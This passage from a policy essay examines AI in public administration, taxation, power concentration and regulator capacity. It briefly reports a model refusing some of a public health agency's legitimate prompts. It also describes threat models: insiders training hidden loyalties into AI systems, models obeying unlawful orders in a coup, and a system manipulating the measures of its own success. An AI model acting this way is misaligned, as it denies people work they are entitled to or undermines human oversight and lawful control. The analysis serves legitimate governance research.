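However, the remaining errors would be harder to find. MiDAS's unreviewed findings were wrong so often that a sample of ten files would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If a capable system made a million decisions and got 2% of them wrong, the errors would affect 20,000 people, half as many as MiDAS falsely accused. But a reviewer who checked 50 random files would have a 36% chance of finding no errors.

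Robodebt's victims could sue together because the program had treated them all the same way. A capable system might write a separate, well-argued explanation for every refusal. A court would then have no single formula to strike down, and each claimant would have to find the flaw in an argument that might be better than their lawyer's. Earlier scandals don't show how to handle this, because in each of them people could understand the mistake once they looked.

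### Rost's six tests

Rost considers what would happen if an AI system held public authority itself. The system he imagines is far more capable than any person or institution at most of the work of governing. It has one limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or replace it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job, since no constitution would help much if it didn't.

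He applies six tests, and an arrangement has to pass all of them:

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
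| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if the gap in ability causes it, so that it would occur however well engineers built the system. He argues that political theorists have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. They never had to state the assumption because every ruler was human.

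The non-domination test comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The usual remedy is to reform the institution or replace the officials, but this doesn't work if the power comes from the AI being more capable than people.

The subsidiarity problem would develop gradually. A parliament that saw the system handle one job well might reasonably give it another, then a third. Every transfer would be democratic, yet elected bodies could end up with very little left to decide. Rost thinks enforceable limits and an independent body to rule on them might prevent this. For resilience, he suggests several AI systems that check one another, so that government doesn't depend on one. These checks would work only if the systems didn't miss the same errors.

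Rost's most important claim is that the checks would fail together. Today they are largely independent. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another. But all of these checks rely on people being able to understand and judge the decision. If nobody can, the same bad decisions will get past all of them, however many checks there are. According to Rost, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on this ability.

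Critics could say that the result follows from the setup, since Rost applies tests from democratic theory to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't designed to fail everything. This only partly meets the objection, because none of those institutions is incomprehensible by definition. The classification is also less firm than the table suggests. Rost concedes that accountability has a structural problem too, since its parts would fail together, and he says that legitimacy would move to the technical group if better tools made the system's reasoning understandable.

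### Central banks, courts and track records

Most people accept an interest-rate rise or a court judgment without following the reasoning behind it. Somebody else usually can follow it, so these cases are not really counterexamples to Rost. Legislators have staff economists who can compare inflation with the central bank's target. A losing party's lawyer can read a 200-page judgment and find the weak step, and a higher court can overturn the judgment. Citizens don't each need to understand a decision as long as enough independent people do and can act on what they find.

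Even this weaker requirement would exclude a system whose reasoning no person could follow. Rost expects a superintelligent authority's reasoning to be impossible to follow, because the system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways that people understand. He seems to underrate the difference between finding an answer and justifying it. An AI system might find a tax fraud by a method that nobody can reconstruct and then point to three invoices that prove it. For many everyday public decisions, such as whether somebody qualifies for a pension, requiring reasons that a person can check would have very little downside. Rost's argument is much stronger for decisions such as how to prevent a financial crisis, where there may be no comparable evidence for a person to check.

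The best defence of authority whose reasoning people can't follow comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In Rost's account, Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Patients who know no medicine but want to get well have reason to follow a doctor whose patients usually recover. On this view, an AI system's track record could make its authority legitimate.

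An AI system's record is useful only if people can judge it for themselves. They can do this for benefit payments, because an agency can have officials redo a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. It is much harder for rare disasters, because a system that caused a financial crisis in one year out of 20 would still have about a 60% chance of causing none in its first ten years.

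Rost adds two difficulties that grow as a system becomes more capable. A powerful system changes the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It can also predict how people will measure its success, and can influence those measurements. If it were much better than its overseers at judging whether the measurements were any good, they would have to ask the system itself. A track record could therefore justify giving a system narrow jobs with visible results, but it would be much weaker grounds for giving it broader ones.

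### Who controls a model that the government has bought

Governments mostly buy frontier models from a few companies, which leaves open who decides what a public body may do with them. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fought over this in court.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over how the department could use Claude. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. It later insisted on terms that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such terms in every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous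 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An agency that already depends on a supplier can't leave it quickly, and the military, which used Claude in national security work, allowed itself six months.

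The courts have disagreed. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided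 whether to do so by November 20 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The California case also produced unusually clear evidence that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down once Claude is running on military systems. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using. Those tests might miss a hidden flaw, so the department has to trust Anthropic to some extent, as it does every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

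In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the government's position, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a serious point, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic's point about surveillance is also serious, because "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and legislators wrote much of that law before such systems existed. It would be better for Congress to decide which military and surveillance uses to allow than for the two sides to settle it in a contract negotiation.

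Civilian agencies often have less control than the military because they use a commercial version that runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. In an epidemic, even a short interruption could be harmful, so an agency should test the same version, with the same safeguards, that its staff will use. OpenAI similarly recommends that federal safety evaluations cover systems as deployed rather than the model alone.

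Contracts also affect whether an agency can meet its duties to the public. If an agency refuses somebody a benefit in March and the person appeals in September, the supplier may have retired the model by then, and the agency couldn't rerun the case. The agency therefore needs a contract that lets it keep the model's inputs, output and version number, and use old versions for as long as people can appeal.

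An agency also needs enough staff who can still decide cases themselves. Suppose its AI system handles 20,000 claims a week, and the remaining staff could decide only 5,000 by hand. Six weeks without the system would leave 90,000 claims undecided. The agency could hardly refuse a higher price or new terms from its supplier.

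## Tax revenue, ownership and concentrated power

A government that replaces its benefits officers with AI saves their salaries but loses the income tax they paid. If employers everywhere do the same, the loss becomes serious, because rich countries rely mainly on taxing wages for their revenue. Replacing workers also reduces the leverage they have because others need them, including their ability to strike and the ability of officials and soldiers to refuse orders. Decisions about where to deploy AI therefore affect who pays for government and who can resist it.

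### A budget with fewer wages

Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If labour's share falls to 40%, the government collects 12 + 9 = 21. Revenue drops by an eighth although total income is unchanged.

If income rose by 14%, the government would collect 24 again. But if benefits for displaced workers cost another 5, income would have to rise by 38% in total.

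The gap between the two tax rates is realistic. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that the United States would collect about 15% of the capital income that AI generates, while the top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on their income. In the paper's most disruptive scenario, AI makes the economy 35% larger after 30 years, 6% of workers lose their jobs, and all the gains go to rich owners of capital. Federal debt still ends up lower than it otherwise would, by 49% of GDP, but the reduction would be 94% of GDP if the same households received the gains partly as wages.

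AI need not bankrupt the state, but the lower tax on capital would cancel about half of the improvement in its finances. Dynan and colleagues warn that the projection may overstate even the remaining half, because it assumes that much public spending will grow more slowly than the economy, which Congress has seldom allowed.

Raising taxes on wages works only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a government could collect from them, as a share of national income:

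R = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the most that a tax on wages can raise falls from 46% to 33% of GDP as labour's share drops from 60% to 40%, and raising that 33% would take a tax rate of 83%. At a labour share of 20%, the maximum is 18% of GDP. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP from all taxes, so a tax on wages alone could no longer raise that much.

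Whether labour's share of income will fall at all is disputed. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, says the worry about the tax base is likely overstated and advises against changing taxes in anticipation of a fall. The American share has stayed near 60% for over a century, which supports Long's view. But earlier machines left the harder thinking to people, and AI may not do so.

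### The labour market in 2026

American employers were expected to add 90,000 jobs in November but cut 6,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) treats the job losses as ordinary monthly fluctuation and notes that unemployment was at its lowest since January 2025.

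The evidence on hiring is more worrying. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study that found the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying more off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

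Kaymak (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports a similar pattern in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because workers in those occupations take longer to find jobs. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or other groups. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, also saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. A month earlier, the company's chief executive had warned of lasting job losses.

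These results can all be true, because slower hiring in some occupations could build up over four years without a jump in any one summer. AI may well be holding back some white-collar hiring, but none of the results resembles the fall in labour's share in the example.

### Ways to replace the lost revenue

The government in the example has to find another 3 a year. The table shows what that would take if people spend two-thirds of national income on consumption, firms spend 5 on computing power, and a public fund earns 5% a year.

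| Source | What would raise 3 a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | A tax rate of 20% instead of 15% | Investment may fall or move abroad |
| Consumption | A tax of 4.5% | People evade it, and it misses what AI systems use themselves |
| Computing power | A tax of 60% | It discourages productive investment |
| Public fund | Shares worth 60 | It takes decades to build |

The increase in the capital tax looks small, but a country that acts alone may lose investment to its neighbours. Korinek and Lockwood would concentrate on taxing rents, which are profits beyond what investors needed to go ahead. If a developer would have built a model for a 10% return and earns 40%, a tax on the extra 30 points doesn't change its decision to build. But a 40% return may compensate investors for the risk of losing everything, and a tax office can't easily tell such compensation from rent.

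Korinek and Lockwood prefer to start by taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't penalise saving. To replace all current American taxes, the rate would need to be about 37.5%. Since poor households spend most of what they earn, Korinek and Lockwood combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. With a payment of $7,500, a household that spends $20,000 would get back the $7,500 it paid in tax, while one that spends $200,000 would still pay a net $67,500.

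For the same reason, *Public finance in the age of AI* recommends taxing AI services when a consumer buys them and exempting firms that use AI to produce something else. It argues that a general tax on computing power would make sense mainly later, when autonomous AI systems use much of the economy's output for purposes that involve no human consumption. In a simple version of its model, the best annual tax on those systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. The government would need enough control over the systems to collect the tax, and the model assumes it has that control. Korinek, a coauthor, holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as Brookings discloses on the paper's web page, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

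A public fund would own shares and use the returns to pay for services or dividends. Dynan and colleagues point out that companies work hard to reduce their taxes but want to maximise what they pay their owners, so public ownership would be harder to avoid than tax. A later government would also find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate. But if the government in the example put 1 a year into its fund and reinvested the returns, it would need about 28 years to reach 60. Borrowing the money would be faster, but would mean using public debt to bet on share prices. The fund might also miss much of the gain if it could buy only listed companies, because AI firms can become very valuable before they sell shares to the public.

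Direct payments distribute money but don't raise it. Giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, more people preferred guaranteed public jobs (39%) than a universal payment (31%) in a future with very little human work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

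OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as "early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, but OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI also suggests that policymakers "could rebalance the tax base" towards capital gains, corporate income and perhaps automated labour (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

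OpenAI acknowledges that the gains may concentrate in firms like itself. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described OpenAI's paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism", arguing that such large reforms won't happen unless somebody fights for them. OpenAI executives have meanwhile backed a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

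Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed *Economic Policy Framework* in June, with measures for three levels of unemployment:

- At about 5%, every American would get a capital account, which could hold shares in AI companies. Displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs would get temporary top-ups.
- At about 10%, unemployment insurance would last longer, and Anthropic would support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided that they applied to all firms.
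- Above historical peaks, the government might need new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, along with universal payments or a public fund.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share and has committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects. But the company is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third level of its proposals, which contains the taxes on its own business. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of the early measures.

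It is also risky to use unemployment as the main trigger. If employers stop hiring rather than lay people off, some young people will give up looking for work, and official statistics will no longer count them as unemployed. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a law could start public share purchases automatically once capital's share of income passed a set level, which would respond more directly to the problem. They also warn that by the time everyone agrees on what is happening, the owners of capital may be powerful enough to block a response.

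### When a state can do without its citizens' work

New taxes can fix the budget without restoring people's leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In its account, economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people's work. A ruler who lets the population starve, for example, soon has too few taxpayers and soldiers.

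AI could weaken people's influence over both firms and governments without anyone planning it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. The more successful firms spend some of their profits lobbying against restrictions on AI, which lets them replace more people. As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what firms produce, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

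In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. If a household spends 40% of its income on land and energy, and its income doubled while those prices quadrupled, it could no longer afford everything it used to buy.

If five AI companies paid half of all taxes, one company's threat to leave might worry a finance minister more than a protest by a million people. Broad share ownership would help somewhat, since the income would belong to citizens by right. A monthly government payment is weaker protection because the government can cut it.

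People without economic leverage can keep political power, at least where strong institutions came first. Pensioners do very little paid work, yet politicians protect their pensions because they vote. Norway has drawn much of its revenue from oil for decades and remains a democracy. But the votes of Norwegian pensioners count because officials, judges and police officers carry out election results, and AI could replace those people too.

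Others doubt that the change will be fast or uninterrupted. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that organisations take decades to adapt to a major technology, as factories did with electric motors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The labour market of 2026 fits slow adoption better than sudden replacement. Slow adoption gives voters time to secure protections while they still have leverage, though it doesn't remove the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

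### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster way to lose control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people's help, and some may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

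Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. The leader of a country or company could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. An insider could secretly train a loyalty into systems that later spread through the army and government. A small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. About 200 will refuse, which may be enough to stop the order. If 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies all make the same choice, a 20% chance of refusing means an 80% chance that every copy obeys.

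The same uniformity could strengthen the check, because all 1,000 copies would refuse unlawful orders if developers reliably trained the model to do so. But whoever controls the training could remove that behaviour from every copy at once. OpenAI's paper therefore calls for audits for "hidden loyalties" and monitoring to stop insiders from using AI to concentrate power, as The Decoder reports.

Competition among developers is the best reason to think such a coup would fail. The leading models are close in ability and open ones are only months behind, so plotters with one company's model would face defenders with a similar one. This protection would weaken if AI sped up one company's research so much that its unreleased models pulled far ahead. It also does little against a president who lawfully commands the army's AI systems and gives them an unlawful order.

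Slow adoption offers more protection in that case, because armies still consist mostly of people. A legislature could require AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and test whether they do, before letting them replace soldiers or police.

However, competition doesn't resolve the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise, because it pushes firms to replace people with AI. Having five evenly matched developers might make a coup much harder but speed up gradual disempowerment.

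### Who controls the leading developers

In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Khan counts about five frontier developers in the United States. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Even with equal shares, five firms would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. New rivals would need enormous sums to join them. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

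Control within the companies is even more concentrated. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. OpenAI's board has answered to a nonprofit foundation since the company reorganised in 2025.

Anthropic's structure, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), divides power between two small groups. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the number of co-founders in the holding company has been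 below three for 90 days.

Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety, and the founders don't choose most of the directors. But outsiders have very little power to correct the founders or the trust, and as few as three people could end up controlling the founders' vote. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow it to be amended.

### Antitrust, voting rules and divided access

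Antitrust law can stop leading developers from buying their rivals or locking up supplies of chips. It is less useful against a company that pulls ahead by building a better model, which is generally legal. It is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court didn't order remedies until September 2025. Breaking up a developer would give regulators more companies to watch, and each would face more pressure to release models quickly.

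Voting rules can keep a company's mission from changing when investors want higher returns, but they can't stop an engineer from altering a model's training without asking the board. A government fund with large voting stakes could outvote founders, but it would put political and corporate power in the same hands, which is a good reason to make such a fund a passive investor.

A developer could divide access to the models themselves by requiring three of five keyholders to approve any change to a model's loyalties or any use without the normal safeguards. If each keyholder had an independent 10% chance of approving an abuse, the chance that at least three would approve it would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single person in charge. Five friends who founded a company together are much less independent than this calculation assumes, so some keyholders should come from outside the company.

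Davidson and his co-authors also want legislators, courts and auditors to have AI as good as the president's or the developer's, and government departments to buy from more than one supplier. An internationally owned AI project would also divide control among countries. Wider access makes theft easier, as it does in a staged release, and shared approval takes time that a government may not have during a cyberattack. But of the three checks, only divided access deals directly with someone who already controls the company or the state.

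## What regulators need in staff, money and access

A rule that three of five keyholders must approve any change to a model's loyalties is useful only if someone outside the company can check whether three of them did. That requires a right to see the records and staff who know how developers train models. In the United States the job would probably fall to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which gets $10 million a year. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, which would be about $10 million an hour if spread evenly over ten years.

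### What capacity consists of

An agency needs expert staff, a budget, computing power, the legal power to demand information, secure storage for what it learns, and the ability to finish its work before the findings are out of date.

Regulators can easily overlook the cost of computing power. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An agent that fails to break into a system in an hour may succeed if given a week. If evaluators gave a model 50 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and $2,000 of computing power per attempt, the tests would cost $1 million per model. Testing ten models a year would use up CAISI's whole allocation and leave nothing for staff. At $100 per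 attempt, the cost would fall to $50,000 per model, but the evaluators would miss any ability that appears only after $500 of computing power, which a hostile state would be willing to spend.

Staff are expensive too. Ordinary federal salaries in the United States are capped just below $200,000, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Some people will accept lower pay for a few years because they believe in the work, but far fewer will do so at an agency that looks like it might not last.

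An agency that holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers will reasonably share less with an evaluator if they expect it to leak their information.

The US government typically takes about three months just to hire someone. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. If the company was progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would once have made in 22 weeks.

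### What the agencies have now

| Body | People | Money | How it gets information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Small staff, no permanent head | $10 million a year | Mostly by agreement with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | Mostly by agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Legal power to demand documents and access to models |
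| Safety staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About 7,000 | More than $1.5 billion a year | Manufacturers need its approval for each aircraft design |

The American and British budgets come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million. The EU figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number of staff there who can test a model is far below 125. The EU has the strongest legal powers over developers, but Britain probably has the best testers.

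CAISI would need fewer people than the FAA's 7,000 safety staff, who oversee airlines, repair shops and pilots across the country, because it would supervise only about five frontier developers. But $10 million is only about $2 million per developer, and it has to cover computing power as well as staff.

CAISI's other problem is instability. In April, the administration fired one new director within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

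A regulator can have many staff and strong legal powers and still fail to find out what it needs to know. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved. The FAA had thousands of safety staff and could have refused to approve the aircraft, but it had relied on what the company told it.

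### What METR saw at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and went through internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

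That adds up to about half a year of one person's time, which even CAISI could afford, but CAISI could not have bought the access that Anthropic gave METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what Anthropic showed it: measurements from training, the computing power spent in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented".

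Access to unreleased models changed the answer to whether AI progress had sped up. Using Anthropic's own index of capabilities, METR found that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz argues that anyone who looked only at released models could have seen steady progress with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview came out. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. The evidence still isn't conclusive, because METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

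Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it would have reassured an official in a way that the private version would not.

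Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's findings, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. These are good terms for an outside evaluator, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and nobody else can check which one fits best.

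Anthropic has a good reason to keep the evidence from its rivals, but that reason applies only weakly to the state. Bank examiners read loan files that the public never sees, and they can go to prison for leaking them. If CAISI could demand the unredacted version on similar terms and store it safely, Anthropic would lose very little secrecy.

Mowshowitz relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would produce the documents only once, for politicians who have few staff able to interpret them. A standing duty on every frontier developer to disclose such documents would be better. It would also be fairer, because under the voluntary arrangement a developer that refuses evaluators can avoid the bad publicity that a more open one risks. After Anthropic let evaluators in, AP (2026) reported, amid calls for a slowdown, that the company was developing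 AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Two companies and a secret about encryption

On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

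Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected and the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name any algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

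The companies can reasonably withhold the methods, since publishing them would help attackers. Withholding the dates is harder to justify, because the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" and the public can't tell whether that means two days or two months. Officials may know more, but they too depend on the dates the companies give them.

From the outside, this disclosure appears to have worked well. The government had time to prepare its advice, and both companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. But the federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so the outcome appears to have depended on two companies' willingness to report. Another company might have kept the discovery to itself or sold it. Since two developers found weaknesses separately, a third could well do the same, and the joint statement points out that American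 labs are not the only ones.

The government also needed people who could judge the claim, and it had them at the NSA, which has employed large numbers of mathematicians for decades. If a developer told CAISI that its model had found a way to crash the bond market, CAISI would have to borrow experts from a financial regulator, and by then the method might have spread.

A law could require developers to report such discoveries to a named office within, say, 72 hours. That requirement would have changed little in this case, and it would be hard to enforce when only the company knows what it has found. Employees are the most likely to reveal a breach. OpenAI wants the law to protect employees from retaliation if they report severe risks to regulators. Protecting them matters more here than the size of the fine.

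### Building CAISI in stages

OpenAI's June plan would build up CAISI before giving it major responsibilities. Congress would first make it permanent and fund it properly. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Like the office that distributed federal semiconductor subsidies, CAISI could hire quickly and pay competitive salaries. Experienced researchers could also join temporarily. CAISI would get access to classified computers, and the security agencies would have to share staff and data on cyberattacks and on biological and nuclear weapons.

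CAISI's pre-release evaluations would become compulsory only once it had enough expertise. It would also certify private assessors, who would track developers' progress towards recursive self-improvement, among other things. It could give grants to help new assessment organisations start.

The order makes sense, because an agency that takes on a duty before it has the staff will either delay everybody or approve models it hasn't examined. But OpenAI proposes no date and doesn't say who would decide when CAISI is ready. If Congress kept the budget at $10 million, the duty might never begin, and developers would still be complying with the law. A fixed date would help if money came with it. So far, a House committee has advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation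 only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

A levy would be more dependable. If each of the five American frontier developers paid $14 million a year, CAISI's income would rise to $80 million, about what the British institute had before its latest increase. Drug companies already pay much of the cost of reviewing new medicines in the United States. Critics say this makes the regulator too eager to please the companies. Setting the levy in law, so that companies can't bargain over it, would reduce this danger.

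### Licensed private auditors

If the state can't match private salaries, it could license private firms to supervise AI developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators that can show their methods will achieve it. Every developer would have to buy supervision from one of these firms. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that fall short.

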